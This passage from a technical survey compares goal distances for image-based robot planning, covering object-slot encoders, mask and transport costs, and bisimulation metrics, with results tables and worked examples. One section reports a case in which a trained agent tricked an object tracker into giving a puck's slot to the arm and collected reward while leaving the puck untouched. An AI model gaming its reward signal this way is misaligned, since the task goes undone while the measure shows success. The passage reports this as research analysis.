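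Matching objects by appearance can also pair the wrong ones. ECRL's encoder mapped colours it had never seen to the nearest familiar ones, such as orange to yellow and brown to green. Because of shading, it could give the same cube different colours in the current view and the goal image, or give two cubes the same colour. With three cubes in colours new to both the encoder and the policy, success fell from 91.9% to 55.0%. The policy had learned from true positions, so this drop shows how confused colours affected its decisions. A reward that matches objects by appearance would be wrong in the same cases.

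### When the arm takes over an object's slot

Zadaianchuk and colleagues initially matched objects in SMORL using SCALOR's tracking rather than appearance. SCALOR gives each object a number and keeps it from frame to frame. This seemed to solve the problem of order, since the agent could follow the goal object by its number.

The agent learned to exploit a flaw in how SCALOR tracks objects. SCALOR assumes that two objects cannot be in the same place and looks for each object near its last position, but in a camera image the arm can be in front of a puck. The agent held its arm exactly over the puck until SCALOR transferred the puck's slot to the arm. It then moved the arm to the puck's goal and collected the reward, leaving the puck behind.

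This is the original failure in another form, because the arm is in place and the object is untouched, yet the distance is close to zero. Matching by appearance prevents this as long as the encoder represents the arm's and the puck's appearances differently. It mostly did in SMORL's scenes, although the arm's appearance varied more than the pucks' because SCALOR encoded it in more poses.

The arm can disturb an object's slot without taking it over. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on deep latent particles and examined 39 moments when a simulated arm touched an object. The object's particle began to change in position, size and appearance in the ten frames before contact, while the object was still at rest. Both a goal distance computed from such a particle and the appearance used for matching would therefore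 change as the arm approached.

Policies trained on these particles learned to reach the object but struggled to grasp and lift it, and they did worse than DreamerV3, a world model that does not divide the scene into objects. A bad goal distance cannot explain the result, because the agents learned from the task's own reward. With two training runs per method, the researchers offer the disturbed particles only as a likely cause. They suggest also giving the policy a running average of each slot to smooth out brief changes. This average would help less during a lift, when the hand stays next to the object throughout.

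## Planning towards a goal image with object slots

SMORL and ECRL used distances between slots to reward a policy during training. A planner can use the same kind of distance at test time if it has a world model that predicts how each slot will change. *Slot-MPC* describes such a system for a simulated robot arm. Its encoder divides the current view and the goal image into four slots each, with 128 numbers per slot. The world model predicts future slots from the slots and actions so far. The prediction for each slot can use the other slots, so a block's predicted motion can depend on where the gripper is.

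The planner scores a plan by the squared distance between its final predicted slots and the goal slots, after matching them one-to-one. It adjusts the actions to reduce this distance and plans again after each action it carries out. The four slots hold 512 numbers, compared with about 75,000 for DINO-WM's patches, so prediction takes much less computation. With a search that samples many candidate plans, a planning step on Meta-World tasks took about 4 seconds with slots and 144 seconds with DINO-WM.

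### From a share of the pixels to a share of the slots

Slots change how much the arm counts in the distance, but the arm still contributes because it has a slot of its own. In the earlier example, a 5 cm hand error changed 40 patches and a misplaced block changed 4, so the hand error counted 10 times as much. Suppose instead that the arm and the block have one slot each, and that either error adds 1 to the squared distance. The two errors then count equally. If the encoder uses one slot for the gripper and another for the forearm, and both change, the hand error counts twice as much as the block error.

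This matters most for plans that move the block but leave the hand out of place. Suppose the hand starts where the goal image shows it, and the planning horizon is long enough to push the block into place but not to bring the hand back. Measured in patches, the distance to the goal rises from 4 to 40, so the planner rejects the plan. Measured in slots, the distance is 1 both before and after, so the plan ties with staying still. But if the horizon covers only the hand's approach to the block, the slot distance still rises from 1 to 2, and the planner leaves the arm where it is.

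Slots count equally only if they also change by similar amounts, which depends on training rather than the designer. Donninelli and Panizon (2026), in *GOLeWM*, measured how much each slot varied across 4,000 Push-T images. For two random images, the average squared distance is twice the total variance, so a slot's share of the variance is also its share of that distance. In the model they analysed, the block's slot accounted for 61% of the variance, the pusher's for 35%, a slot that covered part of the block for 4%, and the background's for less than 0.01%.

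The background therefore contributes almost nothing to this distance, while the pusher still contributes about a third. That suits Push-T, where the pusher's final position is part of the task, but it is less clearly right for OGBench-Cube, where only the cube counts. These shares depend on how far things moved in the recordings, and because the pusher is a small dot, they don't show what happens with an arm that fills half the image. Measuring how much the distance changes for the same amount of hand or object movement would require moving the two separately, as Sakib and colleagues did for whole-image distances.

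A designer could leave the arm's slot out of the sum, much as ECRL's reward leaves out the arm's particles. The planners described below all include the arm's slot.

### Planning on top of a cloned policy

*Slot-MPC* tested its planner on four tasks: pressing a button and pulling a lever in Meta-World, and stacking two blocks and fitting a square nut over a rod in another simulator, robosuite. The encoder and world model were trained on 9,000 recordings of random movement per task. The system also has a policy trained to copy expert demonstrations, with 200 for each Meta-World task and 1,800 for each robosuite task. The planner starts from the policy's proposed actions and adjusts them with three small gradient descent steps on the slot distance.

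Over 50 episodes per task, this system succeeded in 64%, 52%, 42% and 22% of trials, while DINO-WM succeeded in none. The researchers then removed or replaced one component at a time:

| Version | Button | Lever | Stack | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Cloned policy, no planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Planning, no cloned policy | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampled plans, with the cloned policy | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
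| One latent for the whole scene instead of slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| DINO-WM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cloned policy accounts for nearly all of the success. Planning with the slot distance added three successes in 50 when stacking blocks, two in 50 with the nut, and none on the two Meta-World tasks. Differences that small could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the 42% result runs from 29% to 56%. On the Meta-World tasks, the arm often came close to the goal image but didn't fully press the button, or slipped off the lever. A nearly pressed button looks much like a pressed one, so the remaining distance may have been too small to make the planner choose a harder push.

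The slot distance carried some information of its own. Without the policy, the planner started from actions of zero and still pressed the button in 16 of 50 episodes. It never completed the two longer tasks this way.

Slots seem to have helped more as input to the policy than as a way to measure distance to the goal. The system stacked the blocks in 42% of trials with slots, compared with 20% with a single latent for the whole scene. But the policy also takes the latent as input, and with slots it succeeded in 36% of trials without any planning, so most of the advantage did not depend on the planner's distances.

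The comparison with DINO-WM is even weaker evidence about the distance, because DINO-WM had no demonstrations to start from and searched by sampling. When the slot-based system also sampled its plans, it nearly always failed, even though the policy supplied some of the samples. The researchers suspect that sampling led the world model into situations unlike its training data. DINO-WM also had trouble with prediction. In one example with a goal 50 steps ahead, it predicted that the button would be pressed, but the real arm was too far to the right and missed it.

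The zeros also depend on task length. With goals only 25 steps ahead, as in its original tests, DINO-WM reached 56% with the button and 10% with the lever. The slot-based system reached 80% and 86%.

### Changing only the cost

The cleanest way to test a distance is to replace only the cost and keep the encoder, the predictor and the search fixed. *Slot-MPC* does this in one experiment. Its decoder turns each slot into a mask of the pixels the slot represents, so the planner can compare predicted masks with goal masks instead of comparing slot vectors. With this cost, success fell to 58%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Each figure is one to four episodes in 50 below that of the cloned policy without planning, so this cost may have made the policy's actions slightly worse.

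A cost on masks favours the background and large objects over small ones. A mask that covers more pixels can contribute more to the squared difference, so the arm's share of the pixels matters again even though the scene has been divided into slots. A suggested alternative is intersection over union, the overlap between two masks divided by the area they cover together, which doesn't grow with the size of the object.

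*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also plans with masks but compares them differently. Its encoder uses the same 16 slots for every image of an environment and changes only the masks. Each slot describes what something looks like, and its mask shows where it is. Because the current view and the goal share the same slots, the planner can compare their masks by index, without a matching step.

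Comparing two masks patch by patch has the same problem as comparing pixels, because the difference stops growing once the masks no longer overlap. Wen and colleagues therefore add a cost based on optimal transport, the least work needed to move one mask onto the other. Moving a piece of mask costs its area times the squared distance. Because an object's visible area can change when something hides it, the method can also remove or create mask area, at a penalty set by a constant ρ. For a small mask of area A at distance d from its goal, ignoring a smoothing term, the cost works out at

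2ρA · (1 − e^(−d²/2ρ)).

This cost is close to A·d² over short distances and levels off at 2ρA. It keeps rising after the masks stop overlapping, which gives the planner a direction to follow. In the navigation tasks, the cost of moving a mask is also higher where its path crosses a slot that never moves, such as a wall.

With the same trained model, adding the transport cost to the patch-by-patch cost improved results on all seven tasks. Success rose from 82% to 92% on Push-T, from 78% to 90% in two-room scenes with unfamiliar layouts, and from 50% to 58% when the block had an unfamiliar shape. Each of these tests had 50 trials, so the gain on Push-T is five trials. The experiment isolates the effect of the cost, but both versions of the cost compare masks, so it doesn't show how slots compare with a whole-image distance.

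The formula also includes the mask's area, A, so moving a large arm adds more to the transport cost than moving a small block the same distance. Wen and colleagues then weight each slot by how much its mask must change between an observed reference image and the goal, divided by the average over all slots and limited to between 0.05 and 5. If the arm already matches the goal, it can get the lowest weight, so moving it away to push a block adds little to the total. If the arm has to move, its size counts twice, because a large mask has a higher transport cost and also changes in more places. An arm with ten times the block's area would have ten times the transport cost for the same movement, and could also get up to ten times the weight.

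The same system completed 93 of 108 tasks with a simulated robot arm, including 23 of the 30 that required placing an object. A planner that used patches from V-JEPA 2.1, a video encoder, completed 38 tasks and placed no objects. Giving the patch planner the same kind of predictor as the slot system, one that looks up similar past movements, raised its total to 63. Switching from patches to slots accounts for the other 30 successes, but it changes both what the model predicts and how the planner scores those predictions.

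Wen and colleagues also report that their cost follows progress better than the patch cost, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 across three cameras, compared with 0.35 to 0.53. However, they measured progress by the distance from the hand to its goal pose, so a cost that tracked only the arm would do well. The object's distance from its goal would better test whether the cost tracks the task. Following the hand was probably less harmful than usual in these tasks, because the planner received up to two goal images in sequence, and matching the hand to an intermediate image can be a useful step towards picking something up.

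### Predicting what the slots will do

A planner can compare the goal only with predicted slots, so a good distance measure helps little if the predictions are poor. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, studied this on Push-T with VideoSAUR, an encoder that groups DINOv2 patches into slots. They were concerned that a predictor might learn to continue each object's own motion and ignore collisions, so during training they hid the recent history of randomly chosen slots, leaving only the earliest frame to identify each one. The predictor had to infer the missing history from the other slots, the actions and the pusher's sensor readings, and also predict what would happen next.

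Replacing DINO-WM's patches with slots, while keeping the same type of predictor, reduced success from 91.3% to 60.7%. Predicting all the future slots together raised it to 76.0%, and hiding slot histories during training raised it further to 88.7%. The three slot systems used the same encoder and matched distance, so the 28-point improvement came from prediction. The final slot system nearly matched the patch system's success rate and planned more than eight times as fast.

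For these scores, the predictor received the pusher's position and velocity as well as images, and the planning cost included an extra term that appears to compare these readings with their values at the goal. The planner therefore had direct information about part of its goal, the pusher's final position. Wen and colleagues found that such information can help a lot. DINO-WM solved 74% of their Push-T trials from the goal image alone and 88% when the planner also received the pusher's goal state.

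The training data also helped. To make the motion more varied, Nam and colleagues trained the encoder on a version of Push-T in which every object moved at random. In ordinary recordings, the block moves only when the pusher touches it, which might make the two harder to tell apart.

### Cleaner slots

VideoSAUR's slots on Push-T break up objects and mix them with the background, yet *Causal-JEPA* planned well with these slots. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) asked whether dividing a scene cleanly into objects helps planning at all. They used two standard scores that compare the slots' masks with the objects' true outlines.

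The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) looks at pairs of pixels that belong to objects, ignoring the background. For each pair, it checks whether the slots and the true outlines agree about whether the two pixels belong to the same object. If R is the rate of agreement and E is the rate expected by chance, the score is

FG-ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E),

so random grouping scores about 0 and perfect grouping scores 1. Mean best overlap (mBO) takes each true object, finds the mask with the highest intersection over union, and averages these values. Suppose a slot covers a whole 100-pixel block and 100 pixels of table as well. Its overlap score for that block is 0.5, but FG-ARI doesn't penalise the extra table. The team calculated both scores over whole videos, so an encoder also loses points if an object changes slots partway through.

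The same kind of world model was trained on copies of the SlotContrast encoder from different stages of its training. On Push-T, planning success rose with slot quality, with a correlation of 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO, then levelled off once the slots were good. The planner and distance formula stayed the same. But an encoder that has trained for longer may also record positions more precisely or produce representations that are easier to predict, so the correlation doesn't prove that cleaner separation of objects caused the improvement.

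The same team then tested how much of *Causal-JEPA*'s success depended on hidden slots and sensor readings. They varied the number of slots hidden during training and gave or withheld the pusher's readings:

| Encoder and inputs | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast, images only | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| SlotContrast, with pusher readings | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
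| VideoSAUR, images only | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| VideoSAUR, with pusher readings | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

With clean slots and images only, the planner reached 84.7%, nearly the same as the 85.3% for the full *Causal-JEPA* method with VideoSAUR, one hidden slot and pusher readings. Hiding slots helped only when the encoder was weak and the readings were available. With images alone, it made planning worse for both encoders. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the predictor used the readings as a shortcut instead of learning more about how the objects interact.

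The 10-point gap between the two encoders, with images only and nothing hidden, could have several causes. SlotContrast used newer image features, and its slots kept their order well enough for the planner to compare them by index, while the planner had to match VideoSAUR's slots at every step. But VideoSAUR reached 74.7% with slots that did not correspond to objects, so a planner can solve most of these trials without a clean division into objects.

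Slot-quality scores were much less informative on OGBench-Cube. They were high from early in training because the large arm is easy to separate and the small cube contributes little to them. FG-ARI compares pairs of pixels, and an object with ten times as many pixels contains about a hundred times as many pairs, so an encoder can score well while handling the cube badly. Choosing an encoder by such a score can therefore favour the arm, much as a whole-image distance does.

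The cube task is also a weak test of planning. A random policy succeeds 48% of the time, presumably because the cube often starts near its goal, while SlotContrast succeeds 72.7% of the time.

### Unfamiliar colours and shapes

Researchers often argue that a model that represents objects separately should cope better with changes to one of them. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested this by changing colours, sizes, shapes, lighting and camera angles after training. On Push-T, the slot-based planner had the highest success rates when objects changed in appearance, and DINO-WM's fell only moderately. LeWorldModel, which learned its single latent entirely from the task's recordings, did much worse. A new background colour was hard for all three.

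On OGBench-Cube, the slot-based planner and DINO-WM both stayed close to their original success rates under every change. Dividing the scene into objects can't explain this, since DINO-WM has no slots. Both build on frozen features from encoders trained on large image collections, and the researchers consider those features the main source of the robustness.

None of the three could handle a change in an object's shape. The Push-T tests replaced the T-shaped block with an L, a square or a bar, and the round pusher with an L, a square or a plus sign. A block with a new shape moves differently when pushed, so the old predictions no longer hold, even if the encoder gives the block its own slot and the distance measures its position correctly.

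Wen and colleagues tested their planner on Push-T with unfamiliar shapes. Its success rate fell from 92% to 58%, while DINO-WM's fell from 74% to 28%. Wen and colleagues' predictor can look up earlier movements in the same environment, which may help it adjust to how a new shape behaves.

### Slots and a whole-scene latent in one model

Donninelli and Panizon made the most direct comparison between a slot distance and a whole-scene distance. Their model, GOLeWM, learns slots from a task's recordings without reconstructing images. A small network combines the slots into one whole-scene latent of 192 numbers. A predictor for the slots and another for the whole-scene latent are trained alongside the encoder. As in LeWorldModel, an extra loss pushes the whole-scene latents towards a Gaussian distribution.

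A further loss encourages each slot to attend to similar content in every image, so the planner can compare slots by index. It can use either kind of latent. The team trained three models for each task and tested each model in 300 episodes, with goals 25 steps ahead. They also trained a version whose slots learned by reconstructing images:

| Distance used for planning | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | OGBench-Cube |
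|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLeWM, slots | 99.8% | 83.6% | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| GOLeWM, whole-scene latent | 89.8% | 83.0% | 88.1% | 71.3% |
| Slots trained by reconstruction | 99.8% | 84.7% | 81.0% | 63.9% |

Slots helped most on the cube task, where a large arm moves a small object, with a gain of 20.7 percentage points. They made almost no difference in Reacher, where an arm only has to reach a given pose. Both results are consistent with slots giving the object more weight. But slots also helped by 10 points in Two-Room, where a single dot moves between rooms with no other object to represent, so some of the benefit must have another cause.

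The whole-scene latent's Gaussian loss spreads its variance over many directions. On Push-T, the effective rank, which estimates how many directions share the variance, was about 82 for the whole-scene latent and 11 for the slots. When many directions vary by similar amounts, one that records a minor visual detail can count as much as one that records the block's position. A linear probe also recovered the block's angle less accurately from the whole-scene latent, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.94 from the slots.

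The comparison holds the encoder, training data and search fixed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the distance because each distance used its own predictor. The planner may have chosen better plans because it predicted the slots more accurately. Running the candidate plans in the simulator and scoring the real final images with each distance would remove the difference in prediction.

The reconstruction results show that slots alone are not enough. The model trained by reconstruction used the same number of slots, form of slot distance and search as GOLeWM, but scored 15 points lower on Push-T and 28 points lower on the cube task. A small cube adds little to a reconstruction loss, which may partly explain the gap. GOLeWM's slots relied on learning alongside the whole-scene latent. In single training runs on Push-T, removing the whole-scene predictor reduced success from 98.3% to 56.0%,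 and removing the Gaussian loss reduced it to 1.3%.

Removing the loss that keeps each slot's content consistent made the masks overlap more but had little effect on success, which stayed at 97.0%. This fits the finding by Nazirjonov and colleagues that cleaner slots bring little benefit beyond a certain point.

The designers still chose the number of slots for each task (two for Two-Room and Reacher, four for Push-T and the cube), but not how the encoder would use them. On the cube task, all three trained models had a slot that highlighted the cube, but they divided the gripper, the arm and the background differently. So the arm's share of the slots can change between training runs, even with the same settings. This made little difference with goals only 25 steps away, where the three models succeeded in 91% to 93% of trials.

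## Bisimulation encoders that keep what affects reward and dynamics

Unlike masks, keypoints and slots, a bisimulation metric does not require separating a scene into parts before comparing it with the goal. Under this metric, two states are close if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar futures, however different they look. An encoder whose latent distances matched the metric would ignore the colour of the wall, which affects neither. It would also count the robot's arm only as far as the arm affects the reward, which is what a goal distance for moving objects needs. However, someone has to supply that reward, and goal images were meant to make this unnecessary.

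### Rewards now and rewards later

Bisimulation began as a yes-or-no relation. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. When positions vary continuously, almost no two states pass this test, because the slightest difference in reward or motion separates them. Researchers therefore replaced the relation with a distance that grows with the size of the difference. Most encoders use a version that considers only the actions a given policy would take:

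d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γ · W(P(s), P(s′)).

Here r(s) is the average reward that the policy earns in state s, P(s) is the probability distribution over the next state, and γ is the discount factor. An older version takes the largest difference over all actions, which is hard to compute when a robot's actions are continuous.

W is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If P(s) and P(s′) are two piles of sand of equal weight, each spread over the possible next states, W is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Moving sand from state x to state y takes work equal to the sand's weight times d(x, y). So d appears on both sides of the definition, and the distance between two states depends on the distances between their possible next states.

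If every action has a certain outcome, W is simply the distance between the two next states. Applying the definition again and again then gives

d(s, s′) = |r₀ − r′₀| + γ|r₁ − r′₁| + γ²|r₂ − r′₂| + …,

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow from s, and the primed rewards follow from s′. The distance adds up all the differences in reward, now and later, and discounts the later ones.

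### An object, a background and a reward of 1

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step while an object is in place and 0 otherwise. The background may be red or blue. Nothing changes from one step to the next, and γ = 0.9.

Take two states that differ only in whether the object is in place. Their rewards differ by 1, and the next states are the same two states again, so

d = 1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 10.

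If two states differ only in background, their rewards are equal, so d = 0 + 0.9d, which gives d = 0. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, proved that such a metric is at most the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ. That limit is 10 here, so states that differ in the object's position are as far apart as the metric allows.

The same arithmetic covers the arm if the policy can now move things. An object that the policy will put in place in k steps, and then leave there, is 10 · (1 − 0.9^k) from the finished state:

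| Two states compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Object in place and staying there, hand in two different poses | 0 |
| Object in place, and object 5 steps from being in place | 4.1 |
| Object in place, and object 20 steps from being in place | 8.8 |
| Object in place, and object that the policy never delivers | 10 |
| Object 2 cm off target and object 50 cm off, neither ever delivered | 0 |

Once the object is in place, a 5 cm hand error adds nothing to the bisimulation distance, so the exchange rate is 0, compared with roughly 2 to 14 for most of the encoders that Sakib and colleagues measured. Before the object is in place, hand position does affect the distance, because a hand closer to the object brings the reward sooner. The metric resembles a temporal distance in this respect.

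The last row shows a weakness of the metric, which becomes informative about progress only once the policy can already do some of the task. An untrained policy earns no reward, so the metric has no basis for distinguishing a near miss from a bad one.

### Training an encoder to match the metric

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder so that distances between its latents would equal bisimulation distances. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), takes random pairs of recorded steps and minimises

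(‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W₂(P̂(z_i, a_i), P̂(z_j, a_j)))².

The first term is the distance between the two latents, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The rest is the target. P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next latent as a Gaussian distribution. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that squares the distances the sand travels, and for two Gaussians with means μ and covariances Σ it has a simple formula:

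W₂² = ‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + ‖Σ_i^(1/2) − Σ_j^(1/2)‖².

Suppose two images have rewards that differ by 0.3, and the model predicts with certainty that their next latents will be 2 apart. The target distance is 0.3 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.1. If the current latents are 3 apart, training moves them closer together. DBC holds the target fixed during this update, then updates the policy and the prediction model, collects another step of experience and repeats the cycle. The loss has no term for reconstructing the image from the latent.

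In tests on simulated robots, including a walker and a running cheetah, a method that reconstructs images generally did best when the backgrounds were plain. When natural videos played behind the robot, DBC did substantially better than the methods based on reconstruction. In a driving simulator, where the reward combined progress along a highway with penalties for collisions and steering, DBC drove 179 metres on average. Soft actor-critic, which learned directly from the images, drove 123 metres. DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and its own next latent but uses no metric, drove 107. Each method had three training runs.

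These experiments support using the metric to shape a policy's input. They do not test it as a goal distance, because the agents learned from the task's own reward throughout.

The latents also worked for some new rewards. An encoder trained on walking let the same robot learn to stand and to run with the encoder unchanged. But Zhang and colleagues expect that it would fail at picking things up, because a reward for walking doesn't depend on objects and the encoder would leave them out. The same problem can occur with goal images. An encoder trained on a reward for opening a drawer could give the same latent wherever a nearby cup stood. If the goal image showed only the cup moved, the goal would then appear to be reached from the start.

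### A reward is what was missing

The first term of the bisimulation metric requires a reward, so someone who has only a goal image cannot compute the metric. This is circular, because the distance was meant to supply that reward. Someone who already has a reward for the task can train on it directly.

Using an ordinary latent goal distance as the reward does not help. In the earlier example, a hand error raised the whole-image cost by 40 and a misplaced block raised it by 4. If the reward is minus this cost, nothing moves, and the discount factor is 0.9, the bisimulation distances to the goal are 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400 for the hand error and 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 for the misplaced block. The hand error still counts ten times as much, because the metric adds up reward differences over time and does not correct how the reward weights the two errors.

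*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tested DBC's encoder in a maze with added noise and found that its bisimulation latents mainly captured what the reward depends on. This works well when the reward is known, but less well when the later task is unknown. One workaround is to learn the metric from many tasks that have rewards and hope that the encoder transfers to new goals.

### Analogies between tasks

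Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, took that route. They measured distances between tasks, where a task is a pair made of a current state s and a goal g:

d((s, g), (s′, g′)) = |r(s, g) − r(s′, g′)| + γ · W(P(s, g), P(s′, g′)).

P(s, g) describes where the policy goes next from s when it pursues g. Under this distance, closing a red drawer on the left and closing a blue drawer on the right can count as the same task.

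Their system, GCB, trains two encoders. One, φ(s, g), takes a pair of images and learns to match the metric. The other, ψ(s), takes a single image and learns to satisfy

ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g) − φ(g, g),

so that the difference between two latents describes the change from one image to the other. The term φ(g, g) stands for a task that is already complete. A person can then set a task by analogy, giving the robot a before-and-after pair from another scene in place of a goal image of its own scene. The policy receives φ for that pair and ψ for its current view.

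The team tested this with a simulated arm that had to move a drawer to a chosen position or press a button. The drawers varied in colour, position and angle, and up to four irrelevant objects lay nearby. Every method learned from 50,000 recorded steps with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and the tests used new scenes:

| Test | GCB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer, goal image | 53.3% | 48.3% (raw pixels) |
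| Drawer, goal image, video in the background | 44.8% | 28.3% (contrastive encoder) |
| Button and drawer, goal image | 44.0% | 52.2% (variational autoencoder) |
| Button and drawer, goal image, video in the background | 32.2% | 25.5% (pair encoder alone) |
| Button and drawer, analogy | 40.3% | 28.0% (variational autoencoder) |
| Button and drawer, analogy, video in the background | 30.3% | 14.5% (contrastive encoder) |

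GCB's advantage was largest when goals were given by analogy and when backgrounds moved. With an ordinary goal image and a still background, a variational autoencoder did better on the harder task. The autoencoder's encoder learned from the reinforcement learning loss as well as from reconstruction, whereas GCB's encoders did not use that loss. The bisimulation metric seems most useful when the goal image differs from the current scene in many irrelevant ways.

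However, a person still had to choose what the reward measured. In training, it came from the simulator's record of where the drawer handles and the button were. The robot needs no reward at test time, but Hansen-Estruch and colleagues had to supply one for every kind of task the encoder was meant to recognise.

The metric can also treat different tasks as identical if they take the same number of steps. Suppose the reward is 1 once the goal is reached, and actions have deterministic outcomes. If the policy needs 20 steps to press a button and 20 steps to close a drawer, the two tasks give the same reward at every step, so the distance between them is 0. The researchers list this dependence on the number of steps as a limitation. Their trained encoder only approximates the metric, and the analogy results suggest that it distinguishes tasks that the exact metric would treat as identical.

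### What remains when the reward goes

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, dropped the reward altogether. They started from DINO-WM, whose frozen DINOv2 features also record backgrounds, and added a small encoder that reduces each patch from 384 numbers to 32. A world model predicts the next set of reduced patches, w. Alongside the prediction loss, training minimises

(‖w − w′‖ − γ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖)²,

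where T is the world model and the two states and actions come from separate recordings. Planning works as in DINO-WM. The researchers argue that similar futures are enough to make two states equivalent, and that a reward would tie the model to one task.

Without the reward, the definition becomes

d(s, s′) = γ · W(P(s), P(s′)),

and if W measures its transport costs by d itself, this metric is zero everywhere. To see why, let D be the largest distance between any two states. No grain of sand ever has to travel farther than D, so W is at most D, and every distance is at most γD. But D is one of those distances. Therefore D ≤ γD, and since γ is below 1, D must be 0. (The argument needs D to be finite, as it is for any encoder with bounded latents.)

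In the worked example, the object's position now gives d = 0.9d, exactly as the background did, so d = 0 and the distance no longer separates a finished task from an unfinished one. This holds for any policy and any dynamics, because two futures can differ only through the distances between later states, and no reward difference makes those distances nonzero either. The result is the same as setting every reward to zero. Liu, Zang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* that all distances vanish in that case.

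Toso and colleagues support dropping the reward with an experiment in which a reward predictor's error fell to almost zero early in training. They conclude that the reward added little to what the latents were learning. But a reward can matter even when it is easy to predict, as in the worked example, where the distance comes entirely from a reward that is trivial to predict.

The result changes if W uses the Euclidean distance between frozen DINOv2 features as its base distance instead of d. The definition of d is then no longer recursive, so d need not be zero. But if the scene stays still, d is just γ times the whole-image distance between the two states. With γ = 0.9, all differences, including those in the background, shrink to 90% of their original size, so their relative weights stay the same. A metric without a reward therefore either treats all states as identical or takes its weights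 from the chosen base distance.

*JEPA-Bisim* uses the self-referential form in its theory. Its main theorem bounds the difference in planning cost between two states, given their bisimulation distance, and the proof computes W using d. This makes d zero, so the theorem's conditions hold only for an encoder that gives every state the same latent. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee about the encoder the paper actually uses.

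### What keeps the latents apart

The trained encoder did not collapse, because Toso and colleagues added a term that keeps the latents spread out, as LeWorldModel also does. Their term requires a minimum spread, which at first applied in all directions. With that version, the encoder kept the background because preserving it was an easy way to meet the requirement.

They therefore looked at the direction in which DINOv2's features varied most. In PointMaze, this direction mainly corresponded to the background and layout. After initial training (50 epochs in their example), they stopped requiring the representations to vary along this direction and required variation only along the others. The representations of images showing the same state with different backgrounds then moved closer together.

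This helps explain what the encoder discards, but the explanation depends on the background dominating the features, as it happened to do in this scene. If a robot arm filled half the picture, the dominant direction might record the arm, the lighting or some mixture, and the researchers caution that the pattern may not hold for every encoder or environment. The spread in the remaining directions is not tied to the task either, so it could preserve the position of the block or of something irrelevant to the task.

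### Backgrounds in PointMaze and Push-T

The team tested the planner on the original background and under five visual changes: four changes of colour or gradient, and moving coloured dots that never touched anything. They reported each loss relative to the same model's success on the original background. Negative figures mean that success rose. The right-hand column converts the averages back into success rates:

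| Task and model | Original background | Mean relative loss | Mean success under the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% | 63% |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | 82% | 7.8% | 76% |
| PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim | 78% | −3.1% | 80% |
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 48% | 47.6% | 25% |
| Push-T, JEPA-Bisim | 36% | 7.8% | 33% |

Each condition had 50 trials, so the 2-point gap in PointMaze is a single trial, and the apparent improvement under the changes could easily be due to chance. JEPA-Bisim's resistance to new backgrounds is much clearer. With a strong colour gradient, it lost none of its PointMaze success, while DINO-WM lost 40%. The simpler remedy of varying the backgrounds during training closed much of the gap but still left a 22% loss under that gradient.

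On Push-T, both models learned from only 1,000 samples instead of the usual 18,500, so the low success rates are not typical of DINO-WM. JEPA-Bisim solved fewer trials than DINO-WM on the original background but more after the background changed. Its smaller latent may have lost some detail about the block along with the background, though the experiment does not establish this.

The improvement over DINO-WM cannot be attributed to the bisimulation loss alone, because DINO-WM also lacks the reduced patches and the spread term. When the team trained the visual encoder from scratch instead of using DINOv2, the mean loss in PointMaze rose to 29.4%, worse than DINO-WM's. Much of the robustness evidently depends on the frozen DINOv2 features.

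None of these changes tests whether the encoder gives the object more weight than the arm, because PointMaze has no separate object and the goal in Push-T includes the pusher's position. A background is also easy for a metric based on dynamics to ignore because it doesn't affect what happens next, whereas the arm affects nearly everything that does. In the full metric, the reward made the arm's final pose irrelevant once the object was in place. A version based on dynamics alone lacks this reason to give the arm less weight.

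### Collapse, explosion and repairs

The metric can fail during training even when the task has a reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong showed that an on-policy metric is at most the largest difference in reward that the current policy encounters, divided by 1 − γ. If a task gives reward only on completion, an early policy finds no reward, so the bound is zero and the encoder learns to merge states that it will later need to tell apart. The policy depends on that encoder, so it has more trouble finding the reward.

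The latents can also grow without limit. The target for each distance includes a predicted distance one step later, so if the prediction model keeps placing the next latents farther apart than the current ones, each update raises the targets. Because the metric is bounded, the latents can be bounded too, which prevents this growth. In the worked example, no distance may exceed 10, so the encoder and the prediction model can keep every latent within 5 of the centre.

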